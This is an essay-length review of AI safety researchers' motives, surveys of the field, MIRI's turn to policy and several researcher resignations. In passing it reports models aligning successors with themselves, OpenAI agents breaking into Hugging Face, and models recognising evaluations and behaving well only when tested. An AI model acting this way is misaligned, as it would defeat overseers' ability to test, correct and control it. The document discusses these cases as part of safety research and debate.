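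Researchers build "model organisms", models that they deliberately make misaligned in order to study them. Hubinger thinks this work is critical even when it teaches nobody how to fix misalignment, because it produces evidence that the hard problems are real. In his view, the rest of the world will need to see that evidence before it invests heavily in solving them.

However, he writes almost nothing about himself. His document argues about what he and his colleagues should be doing, which justifies the research but leaves readers to infer why he does it. Someone who agrees with the whole argument could still have taken the job for another reason, such as the salary.

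### Reducing the risk without solving the problem

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, has stayed in the field after giving up on its most ambitious aim. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. In December 2025, Nanda (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that his team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to solving particular problems that matter for AI going well. The team would choose problems it was well placed to solve and check its progress with tests on current models. The next day, in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he presented the team's posts as its thinking about how to have an impact.

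Ngo replied to the announcement by complaining that whole parts of the field, not just Nanda's team, were no longer even trying to do something that could solve alignment. Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, answered that some people do believe they can reduce the risk substantially without a deep theory of intelligence. His examples included monitoring the reasoning that models write out, limiting the damage a misaligned model can do, and using AI to help people oversee AI. He thought any of these could prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps nobody would know in advance that the problem had been solved.

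Shah accepted that any reasonable grouping of researchers within the field has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but he still expected the field as a whole to reduce risk substantially. Ngo was much less confident. He thought interpretability and theoretical work on the nature of agents were about the only robustly good parts of the field, and he was unsure whether most of the rest helped, did harm or made no difference.

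Ngo and Shah had also misjudged each other's beliefs. Ngo conceded that "given up" was too strong a description of people like Shah. Shah had assumed from reading Ngo's work that Ngo thought doom was likely, and was surprised to learn that he put the probability below 50%. If two specialists can misread each other like this, outsiders should be careful about inferring a researcher's motives from the kind of work he does.

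Rohin Shah was once much more hopeful about AI than people usually expect a safety researcher to be. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, from August 2019, he made an extremely rough guess of 90% that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, assuming the people then most concerned about the long-term future did nothing more about it. He was a PhD student already working on AI safety at the time, so he evidently didn't think he needed to expect disaster to have a reason to work on preventing it.

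Other people value the research for its effect on the field. A commenter on Shlegeris's talk listed three benefits. Research done now trains people who can solve problems later, when there is better evidence about what powerful systems are like. It gives the field enough credibility that developers will listen. It can also make clear which systems are dangerous, so that people are less likely to build them. The commenter thought the last three of Shlegeris's five steps didn't matter much. Shlegeris had mentioned field building in the talk, but only among what he called his "lame meta reasons".

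### Enjoyment, money and standing

When a student asked whether he ever considered what he enjoyed, Shlegeris said that he multiplied the value of projects he really liked by two or three. If he triples it, a project he would otherwise value at 4 beats a dull one worth 10. Some of the bonus may reflect how much better he works when he is interested, but an outsider can't tell how much. Roth also took pleasure in interesting problems, but he didn't enter it in a calculation. Ngo has described working without that pleasure on a safety project at DeepMind in 2019. He got very little done, and he now thinks this was because he felt alienated from the work.

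In the 2026 discussion of *What just happened?*, participants mention money mainly as something they have given up. One commenter, who had passed up a salary in capabilities work, gave self-preservation as his motive, although everyone else would benefit too. Another admitted that a lot of money would make everyday life much nicer, and wondered whether better funding for their research would make them feel less bad about forgoing that money.

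Ngo thinks many people in AI want to pull some lever that feels important, and that the big levers usually come with money, prestige and closeness to power. He writes that this was "a large part of why I joined OpenAI originally" (he had joined by 2021). He suspects that most people who joined before him cared less about prestige than he did, but that similar feelings distorted their reasoning.

Such an unflattering admission is easier to believe than a boast. But Ngo made it about five years later, after he had left OpenAI and turned against its approach, and people often remember their old motives in a way that suits their new opinions. He does have some evidence besides memory. While writing the post, he looked up an old article that questioned the AI safety community's reluctance to criticise the companies, and discovered that he had voted strongly against it. He was horrified to see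 how sycophantic he had been. He thinks he voted that way because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, though that explanation still relies on his memory.

An online forum user called Prometheus has described the loss of standing that comes from arriving late in AI safety. He had planned since 2015 to work on AI, and in the autumn of 2022 he left a job in cybersecurity and took a grant to learn alignment research for a year. For the first time, he felt content that he was working on something both neglected and enormously important. Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT and even his mother was talking about AI. Safety organisations that rejected him said they typically had 400 to 700 applicants for each job, so an average applicant's chance was 0.25% at best.

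Prometheus says that he hates prestige and isn't a careerist. He had wanted to do vital work that hardly anyone else knew about, and he admits that this was vanity. He sees that the importance of AI safety no longer explains why he in particular should work on it, because other talented people would fill any job he failed to get. Yet he finds it hard to go back to anything less important. He wants more people to join the field, but part of him resents the newcomers as competition.

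One of his readers wrote that several important topics had fewer than five people seriously working on them, so he could still find something neglected if he looked at narrower questions. Others pointed out that AI companies needed people with his background to protect their models from theft. This was sensible advice for somebody who wanted to reduce the danger, but it would help somebody who missed being early only if the narrower topic gave him the same feeling.

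### The reasons a group accepts

All these people were explaining themselves to an audience that already cared about AI safety. The sociologist C. Wright Mills thought that audiences matter a great deal to this kind of explanation. In his 1940 essay *Situated actions and vocabularies of motive*, he described motives as reasons that people claim for themselves and attribute to each other, and he rejected the idea that a stated motive is the outward sign of something inside the person. He thought each social setting has its own typical set of motives. He also argued that language helps people coordinate their actions, because listeners use a person's words to predict what that person will do.

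The reasons AI safety researchers typically give for their work have changed, if Ngo's history is right. In 2015 Soares said MIRI's research was guided by what nobody could solve even if the problem were far simpler. In a 2018 essay, a character who spoke for Yudkowsky repeatedly urged people not to look for direct links between the research and its uses. Ngo thinks researchers were expected to justify their work by such links only later, as effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, came to influence the field. By then, a researcher who had entered the field out of curiosity would have had a reason to talk about impact instead.

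Shlegeris gave his talk to an effective altruism club and presented his choice as a chain of probabilities. When a student asked whether MIRI chose its research in the same way, he said no, and explained that he used this kind of thinking to decide whether to change jobs. His five beliefs may have been sincere, but they were also the sort of explanation his listeners would recognise as a good one. One reader of the transcript especially praised how often Shlegeris said "I don't know". In a group that admires candour, admitting doubt or a selfish motive can also earn respect, so an admission in these accounts isn't necessarily true just because it is embarrassing.

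People also explain themselves differently when accused. *The Continuing Significance of Vocabularies of Motive for Symbolic Interactionist Thought* reviews research on how people use accounts of their motives to avoid stigma, including during conflicts. Ngo gives Christiano some credit for explaining why he worked on RLHF, but finds the explanation defensive. Christiano was answering criticism, so defensiveness is hardly surprising, and it doesn't show that he started for different reasons.

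Sociologists can take Mills's approach too far. The sociologist Colin Campbell writes in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* that most of his colleagues came to treat stated motives as justifications and excuses that serve some social need, and so stopped studying motives in the older sense of what an action means to the person who does it. He had already argued in *Reexamining Mills on Motive* (1991) that Mills mainly proposed to study vocabularies of motive rather than people's talk about motives, and that nobody had yet done the research Mills had in mind.

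Campbell's complaint is relevant to AI safety. If everyone in a group says they want to prevent a catastrophe, they may be repeating the accepted formula, or they may have joined because they wanted to prevent one and the group was full of people who wanted the same thing. They would say the same words in either case. What they do later is better evidence, and Mills's remark about future action is useful here. Listeners can check an explanation against later actions only if it rules something out. Shlegeris told his audience what would make him reconsider his work, so if he had come to believe that general AI was a century away and carried on as before, they would have had grounds to doubt his explanation.

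### Motivated reasoning

Ngo complained that arguments from impact are easy to distort, because a researcher can nearly always find a scenario that favours her project. He thinks that a strong wish to have an impact can bias the choice, as money and prestige can, since a person who badly wants to matter will tend to favour scenarios in which she does.

Ngo gives himself as an example. In 2022 or 2023 he heard Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argue that faster progress in algorithms would make AI safer by reducing the stock of unused computing power. Ngo now thinks he flinched away from the possibility that Altman didn't mean it. He changed his mind only after hearing that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the world's computing power.

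None of this requires anybody to lie. The commenter whose research group had withheld its ideas about capabilities added that intelligence doesn't stop people drifting towards convenient beliefs, because intelligent people just produce cleverer justifications. In the discussion of Prometheus's post, someone described an acquaintance who disapproved of advertising, went to work for Google, gradually came to think better of it without hearing any new argument, and went back to disapproving after leaving. One anecdote proves little, but it shows the pattern to look for, in which a person's opinions change with their employer and not with the evidence.

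The same commenter thought that people who keep turning down rewards often do it by letting the fear of doom overrule all their other wishes, much as some people avoid sex because they are afraid of hell. He considered this unhealthy and a poor state of mind for conceptual research. The man who had passed up the higher salary said that whenever he feels drawn towards status, he treats the feeling as a warning of a trap. Neither man could verify what he said about his own mind or other people's.

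Ngo tries to avoid that difficulty by comparing what people said with what they did. Some researchers argued that companies should pursue language models because these were a safer route to advanced AI than reinforcement learning. Ngo takes alignment researchers' later use of RLHF on those models as significant evidence that the argument was insincere. The evidence would be stronger if he had shown that the same individuals made the argument and later used RLHF. Someone could also think that training an agent from scratch with reinforcement learning is dangerous, but that using a little of it on a model that already imitates people is acceptable.

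Even if he is right about their motives, their argument might still be correct. If the reasoning is laid out, readers can judge it without considering who wrote it. Hubinger's employer sells AI models, which gives him a possible motive for calling the present ones well aligned and another for stressing how much research remains to be done. Neither motive affects whether training on long tasks will produce systems that seek power, and researchers can test that.

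Motives matter more when people have to take someone's word. Suppose half of all projects are good, and an impartial expert recommends 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad. A project she recommends has a 90% chance of being good. Another expert also recommends 90% of the good projects, but he enjoys the work so much that he recommends 60% of the bad ones too. A project he recommends has only a 60% chance of being good. If he recommended good and bad projects equally often, the chance would stay at 50%, so his recommendation would be uninformative, but it still wouldn't be evidence that a project is bad.

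The students who heard Shlegeris could judge his first four steps for themselves, but they had to take his word for the fifth, which was about his own research. He in turn was relying largely on Soares, whose organisation he worked for.

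## What surveys of researchers show

Few AI safety researchers publish essays about their motives, but surveys can reach those who don't. So far, surveys have mostly covered what researchers expect to happen, and rarely why they do the work. The results suggest that doubt about the field is common among its researchers, though most of the doubters don't seem to expect a catastrophe.

### Doubts inside the field in 2024

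In April 2024 AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, posted a survey on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk. About 125 alignment researchers took part. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that they generally did not think that alignment research was on track to solve alignment, or that existing projects covered the plausible approaches well. AE Studio has since written in an open letter that fewer than one in ten believed today's methods would solve the core problem before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. The rest did not necessarily expect failure, because respondents answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and some may have chosen the middle.

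Respondents were more positive on another question. They were fairly hopeful, or at least not pessimistic, that the field would make significant progress before AGI. A researcher can consistently believe both that the work will help a good deal and that nobody will finish it in time. If partial progress is worth something, the expected-value argument for doing the research is as strong for that researcher as for an optimist.

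Respondents also had to guess what the community as a whole believed. They underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about progress, and expected them to think AGI would arrive within five years, though most did not. Even researchers in the field may therefore think it is gloomier than it is.

More than 60% of respondents supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. If fewer than 10% thought the field was on track, at least half supported this without agreeing that the field was on track. Many were apparently doing the research while wishing they had more time for it.

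Most respondents to the survey disagreed that "advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals". Most also disagreed that researchers should avoid any alignment work that has some probability of advancing capabilities. Berg and colleagues suggest that respondents thought capabilities were advancing too fast for alignment research to add much. The survey didn't ask for reasons, so respondents may just as well have thought that the benefits outweighed the harm, or found it convenient to think so. The second statement is also so strict that someone could reject it and still believe, as Ngo does, that alignment researchers did a lot to speed up AI.

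Respondents considered evaluations and interpretability the most promising research, and theoretical work the least. Berg and colleagues suspect that people favour these topics because they offer prestige and quick, tangible, measurable results. But the survey asked which topics were promising, not which ones people wanted to work on or why. Someone might rate evaluations highly because a regulator can use them. AE Studio also has an interest in the matter, since it pursues neglected approaches and says that most of them would count as theoretical work, the category respondents rated lowest.

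### Who answered AE Studio

One reader of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer version of the report, had started the survey but gave up because it was long and asked about things that didn't interest him. He guessed that those who finished were mostly junior, valued their time less and often weren't fully employed in the field. AE Studio replied that about 80% had funding for their work, about 75% had been doing it for more than a year, and the sample included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

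That reply shows that most respondents were doing alignment research, but not that they were typical of alignment researchers. Only about 40% had been involved for two years or more. AE Studio promised to donate $40 for each eligible respondent to an AI safety organisation of their choice, and 63 of the 93 choices went to AI Safety Camp or SERI MATS, both of which train newcomers. Nobody knows how many researchers saw the invitation, so the response rate is unknown. AE Studio found that excluding some kinds of respondent made no significant difference to its main results, but excluding respondents can't correct for people who never replied.

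The phrase "on track" causes a separate problem, because people can disagree about the goal. In July 2026, *Community polls on alignment controversies II* used the same phrase about research on s-risks, the risks of suffering on an enormous scale. A commenter on the polls said his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how the organisers defined their terms. Another participant changed an answer considerably after learning what the organisers had meant.

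### Risk from too little research

An older survey gives more detail on what pessimists in the field think research could achieve. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at places including OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021) reports that 44 replied, about 38%.

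For both questions, respondents estimated how likely it was that "the overall value of the future will be drastically less than it could have ...". One question was about this happening "as a result of humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the other was about it happening because of "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". The mean answers were about 0.3 for too little research and 0.4 for systems not doing what people intended, and the medians were 0.2 and 0.3.

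Blaming a bad outcome on too little research implies that more research would have prevented it. In his notes, Bensinger asked people to compare the real future with that of a similar world that had made a huge effort, such as having 10,000 well-coordinated top researchers work for 200 years before AGI. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible should therefore give a low answer to the question about research and a high one to the question about AI systems, while someone who expects AI to be safe anyway should give low answers to both. Someone who gives a high answer to the research question is confident that the problem can be solved but doubts that enough people will work on it.

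Some respondents explained why their two answers differed:

| Risk from too little research | Risk from AI not doing what people intended | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | Developers might ignore what the research tells them to do |
| 20% | 90% | Research is necessary, but success also requires a major effort on many other things |
| 26% | 66% | Developers might apply a solution badly, competition might make safety too costly, or there might be no solution |
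| 73% | 70% | Some dangers other than misalignment also have technical solutions |

The respondent who answered 20% and 90% is a pessimist who doesn't blame most of the danger on a shortage of research. On those figures, even an enormous research programme would leave a large risk, but it would still be well worth having because it would remove 20 percentage points.

None of these answers gives the value of one more researcher. Bensinger's hypothetical effort amounts to two million years of work. If it removed a 20% risk, each year of work would lower the risk by 1 in 10 million on average, and a forty-year career would lower it by 1 in 250,000. Early research probably adds more than the average, but much of the benefit might depend on all 10,000 people working together.

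Bensinger had expected his colleagues to be more pessimistic. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put more than a 10% chance on a claim similar to the one in his question about research. Among the 19 safety and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations in 2021, only 11 (58%) did. He also noticed that people who gave high probabilities wrote more comments. If the same is true of essays, anyone who judges the field by its published writing will overestimate its pessimism.

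About half of the 44 respondents put the risk from too little research at 20% or more. Because another 73 people didn't reply, the true share among everyone Bensinger asked could be anywhere from 19% to 81%. He warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied, or that they might have adjusted their answers because they knew his views.

People also read the questions differently. One respondent, who gave an answer of 50% about AI systems not doing what people intended, said it would be nearer 15% on a narrower reading. Another gave research a 15% share of the risk but would have doubled that share if "research" had included work done while building the first AGI. Interviewers have the same difficulty, even though they can ask people what they mean. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews with AI safety experts, warns that the experts were often answering subtly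 different questions. Many of them criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview.

### Field leaders in 2026

Those results predate the present generation of AI systems. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the most recent survey of prominent people in the field, dates from February 2026. It covers 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small conference for leaders in work on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. Only nine put it at 70% or more. The question included causes other than AI, and some respondents counted futures they didn't consider bad. One thought permanent disempowerment quite likely but put the chance of extinction below 10%.

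So the typical leader thought humanity would probably avoid these outcomes. This is compatible with AE Studio's finding, because people can believe that alignment research is behind schedule and still expect luck, politics or later work to prevent them. The two surveys had different respondents and were two years apart, so they can't show how many people hold both beliefs.

Leaders were less enthusiastic about putting more resources into technical research. The organisers asked which of 14 areas most needed significantly more resources, allowing up to three choices. Only 15% of the 58 respondents chose technical AI safety research, placing it tenth. Advocacy, policy, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States all ranked near the top. Respondents may have thought that politics would decide the outcome, or that research already had a larger share of the available resources.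 According to the organisers, attendees broadly agreed that the field was short of talented people rather than money. Someone who believes this might advise a donor to fund advocacy and a gifted researcher to stay in research.

Among the leaders surveyed, those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing misaligned AI from taking over, and the rest leaned substantially towards spending less. Believing that time is short evidently did not make the first group give up on the problem.

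One commenter on the leaders' survey complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared certain ideas, and had then sent them memos promoting some of those ideas. An organiser agreed that the group was selective but thought the memos had less influence, since many people had probably answered before reading them. The commenter also found the questions about spending confusing, because some people may have asked for more spending on everything while others may have assumed a fixed budget and shifted spending between areas.

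### What other AI researchers think

Surveys of AI researchers in general are less relevant to motives, but they show whether people outside safety research think the work is worth doing. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is based on 111 replies, mainly from academics, to about 1,090 emails. Only 17% agreed that "safety work often slows important progress and wastes time", and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43% thought that people generally overstated those risks, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. A fair number of respondents must therefore have supported concern about risks they considered overstated.

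The statement about wasted time combines two complaints. Someone might think that safety work wastes time without slowing anything down, or that it slows progress and that this is a good thing. People can also reject the statement without thinking that the work will succeed.

Safety researchers' average agreement with it was 2.14 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.86 for engineers and researchers in industry, so the people who did the safety work were no keener to defend it. But the nine averages that Field gives for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that they come from only seven people. If one of the seven had answered 5 instead of 2, the average would have risen by 0.43. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

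In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues ran a much larger survey, asking AI researchers what one thing worried them most and letting them reply in their own words. They published the results in March 2026 as *What are AI researchers worried about?* Malicious use was the most common worry, at about 11%. Only 3% named existential risks, and 4% named alignment and control. The researchers replied two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and their worries may have changed since.

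AI Impacts, a research group that focuses on existential risk, got a very different impression by asking for a probability. Half the respondents to its 2023 survey put the chance of AI causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more, according to *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a Scientific American article critical of the question. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide their uncertainty. The results are compatible, however, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and worry more about misinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey is also selective, since they invited nearly 100,000 published researchers and analysed 4,260 replies, about 4%.

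In any future study of motives, many researchers will tick "preventing a catastrophe" if they choose from a list that includes it, but fewer might mention it if they had to answer in their own words.

### Scientists' motives, and the question nobody has asked

Studies of other scientists show what a survey of AI safety researchers' motives could look like. In 2011, the sociologist Alice Lam published a study of why British university scientists take part in commercialising their research. She distinguished three motives: "gold" (money), "ribbon" (reputation and career rewards) and "puzzle" (the satisfaction of solving problems). From 36 interviews and a survey of 735 scientists, she found that many took part for reputation or out of curiosity, and that money mattered relatively little.

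Cook (2022), in *Optimists at Heart*, applied Lam's three categories to people who research AI for games. He contacted 114 authors of conference papers and received 27 replies. Before mentioning any motives, he asked why they had written a recent paper, and about half brought up personal interest. They later rated a list of motives from 1 to 5. Personal interest had the highest average, 4.7, and commercialisation had the lowest, 1.93, falling to 1.5 among those under 30. Cook warns that with so few replies the numbers are little better than anecdotes.

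He also read every AI paper from a 2021 games conference and found none that mentioned personal interest. Authors instead wrote about saving developers money or giving AI new abilities. The reasons given in a paper's introduction are therefore a poor guide to why it was written, and this probably applies to papers that open with the dangers of advanced AI.

The low score for money may be misleading too. Cook notes that Lam found a strong social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Some of the scientists Lam studied said openly that they wanted money, but many didn't want to discuss it. AI safety researchers may feel similar pressure to say they want to prevent a catastrophe, and they may find it harder than people who study games to admit that they are motivated by curiosity.

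No published survey of AI safety researchers seems to have asked the same people both whether they expect the research to succeed and why they do it. Respondents to AE Studio's survey described the typical alignment researcher, and a language model's summary of their answers mentions pragmatic altruism, ambition and intrinsic motivation, but these answers describe their colleagues' reputation. AE Studio also found that respondents were more prone to negative emotion than the general population, and guessed from this personality test result that the trait might partly explain their interest in AI safety.

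Other studies come close but don't combine the two questions. *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews* describes conversations in which Vael Gates asked 97 AI researchers whether they were interested in working on alignment, and why or why not. Most people in safety research have already answered that question by joining the field. *Seeking participants for study of AI safety researchers* is a Boston College doctoral student's request for volunteers to be interviewed about how they find meaning and motivation despite "doomerism" and a lack of feedback. That topic is much closer, but the request describes a planned study, not results. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, but the survey was about the use of human research in their field.

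Separate surveys of expectations and motives can't show how common a motive is among researchers who doubt the field will succeed. Suppose one survey finds that 60% of researchers have such doubts, and another finds that 50% work in the field mainly out of curiosity. Anywhere from 17% to 83% of the doubters could then be mainly curious. Narrowing that range requires asking the same people both questions.

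Such a survey would still have to measure motives that people dislike admitting. Social scientists sometimes do this with a list experiment. They give half the respondents four harmless reasons for doing a job and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, such as status, and ask only how many apply. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% of people probably have the sensitive motive, but no one has had to say so individually. With 125 respondents, the margin of error would be roughly 35 percentage points either way, and reducing it to 12 would take about 1,000 respondents. *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* cites a 2025 estimate of about 1,100 full-time staff at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. The estimate probably misses a few thousand others, but a survey of that size would still need replies from a large part of the field.

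## Who joins, stays and leaves, and the reasons they give

People's career choices after they stopped expecting research to make AI safe are better evidence of their priorities than their survey answers, because changing jobs can mean losing a salary, a team and years of specialised skill, while filling in a survey takes almost no effort. However, the evidence on career choices covers far fewer people. Some went into politics, some resigned, and some stayed at companies that they think may cause a disaster, or even joined one. The size of the risk they expect doesn't explain the difference very well, because several people with nearly the same forecast made opposite choices.

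### MIRI's turn to politics

In December 2020, eleven months after Shlegeris gave even odds that his research at MIRI was the right kind, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the private research he had been most excited about had "at this point, largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They had been looking for a new foundation for AI that people could align, one that didn't depend on gradient descent, the standard way of training a model by adjusting its parameters in many small steps. A MIRI employee, speaking only for himself, has since said that the attempt was the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing.

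MIRI had changed its mind before. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment in about 2003. After the disappointment of 2020, its staff spent two years looking for a better plan, during which Yudkowsky wrote "Death With Dignity".

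MIRI's new plan, described in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024), put policy and communications ahead of research. Malo Bourgon, who had recently become MIRI's chief executive, wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the organisation had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop. The public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. An article by Yudkowsky was TIME magazine's most visited page for a week, and at a US Senate forum Bourgon attended, Senator Chuck Schumer began by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday was.

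Bourgon still thought political efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but he chose them because every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work. To justify switching from research to politics, MIRI had to believe that another year of effort would achieve more in politics, not just that research was unlikely to succeed.

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed in a note to Bourgon's update. She agreed that communications and policy work could help in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run. She wanted its researchers to do technical work that regulators could use, such as developing safety standards and the measurements behind them. She also expected that, over the next one to three years, persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building agreement among scientists would achieve more than hoping for substantial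 regulation. The dispute was about who would listen and what MIRI was good at, so people could take either side without changing their estimate of the danger.

One reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would succeed only in discouraging people from technical research. Another asked whether staff hired for their technical ability could do political work. A MIRI employee had earlier argued that hundreds of people should keep trying hundreds of approaches to alignment, even though Yudkowsky and Soares no longer had one they wanted to pursue themselves. If he was right, a newcomer shouldn't treat MIRI's change of direction as advice to do the same.

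By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research. It still supported some alignment research, but much less than before. It had also set up a technical governance team, whose work is fairly close to what Thiergart had asked for. That team drafted the 2025 proposal for an international agreement on superintelligence. Also in 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public.

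### Leaving because others are doing enough

Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job in December 2025 for the opposite reason. He told Transformer that there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment research because he thought current methods would be enough.

He did not think everyone should stop. In a reply to Hubinger's essay on the hard problems of alignment, he wrote that Anthropic's researchers were doing a great job and should keep at it, "but the rest of us should go do something else". He added that the world would be in terrible shape if those researchers all quit. In other words, he thought an extra researcher outside Anthropic would make little difference.

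Garriga-Alonso's optimism depends on a chain of scalable oversight, in which each generation of AI models helps people align the next. As evidence that models are easy to correct, he cites an experiment in which training a model to satisfy a lie detector cut its rate of lying from 25% to 5%.

Hubinger agreed that the current level of investment was working for current models. But he described how the chain of models could fail even if no single model was strong enough to take over the world. If people use a misaligned model to help design its successor, that model could align the successor with itself instead of with them. The more capable successor could then pursue the aims the two models shared. He also said that Anthropic still relied heavily on people to catch alignment problems, so the company was some way from the process that Garriga-Alonso was counting on.

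Garriga-Alonso's plan is safer if each model is only a little more capable than its supervisor. Hubinger thought AI capabilities were growing exponentially, which would widen the gap with every generation. Another researcher objected that this depends on the units used to measure capability. Suppose one model can complete a one-hour task half the time and its successor can complete a two-hour task half the time. If a two-hour task splits into two independent one-hour parts, the older model completes it 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5), compared with 50% for the newer one. The same calculation applies to models that complete 100-hour and 200-hour tasks half the time, so the gap stays constant on this measure. Hubinger replied that people may not be able to split up oversight of a more intelligent system in this way. Neither had a measurement of how hard oversight becomes as the gap grows, which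 the plan depends on.

Someone who accepts the plan can still question the decision to leave the work to Anthropic. Its researchers work for a company that sells the models, and they have friends and own shares there. The METR and Redwood staff who investigated the attack on Hugging Face were useful partly because they did not work for OpenAI. If everyone outside the companies had taken Garriga-Alonso's advice, few qualified people would have been available to send. Rebuilding a field of outside researchers would also take years if he turned out to be wrong.

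Garriga-Alonso warns that people who work on a problem have an incentive to make it seem bigger, to protect their jobs and their sense of importance. The warning is fair, but someone who has resigned also has an incentive to believe that the work was no longer needed. He suggests that people turn to the suffering of farmed animals, the welfare of digital minds, bioterrorism and the danger of one person gaining permanent power over everyone else. His own interests have stayed closer to his old field. *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, a profile published by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, describes him as an independent researcher whose work includes open-source "self-alignment".

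### Three resignations from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since the company formed it in early 2025, according to Landymore in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. He left on 9 February 2026. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma reprinted his letter to colleagues, in which he wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, not only from AI or bioweapons. He also wrote that he had seen how hard it was for people to act on their values, both in himself and at Anthropic, where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He planned to write, and hoped to study poetry.

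Sharma said in the letter that he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic, and that he was proud of having developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and put them into use. Nothing in it suggests that he thought his research had failed. He had described the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, but confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them. So readers can't tell whether he meant ordinary deadlines or something more serious.

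Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argued that competition leads every frontier AI company to invest too little in safety. He thought that just keeping AI progress at its current speed could be a success. He believed that engineers could build the technology to do this, but that political will was missing and companies that agreed to restrain themselves together might face antitrust claims.

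Benton doubted that governments would have the will to act while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening inside them. He wrote that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He hoped his work at METR would help show that independent checks are possible. Unlike Bourgon, he responded to a political problem by doing a different kind of technical work, because he thought politicians and the public lacked evidence that evaluators could supply.

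News of Jacob Coxon's resignation, in the second week of September, reached far more people. Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes him as a pretraining researcher, meaning he worked on the stage of training in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. This is capabilities research, so his departure is not an example of a safety researcher losing faith in safety research. He said he was leaving the industry altogether.

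*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Coxon criticized both of his employers, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as responsible. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) adds that he was particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would increase their own capabilities.

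Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors. He expected it to, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He was also troubled that models now recognize when someone is testing them, and reason about it. Safety researchers rely on these tests, and learn less from them if a model can behave well just while it is being tested.

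He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there vested. He still held shares in OpenAI, so a public warning about both companies could only lower the value of what he owned. The money he gave up is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. His experience of the two companies and the arguments he gave do bear on its accuracy, and other people can check the arguments for themselves.

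### Staying with the same fears

Two of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him and kept their jobs. Hubinger, who had been Benton's manager, wrote that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. According to Nolan, Marks said that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that can nudge them towards better behaviour.

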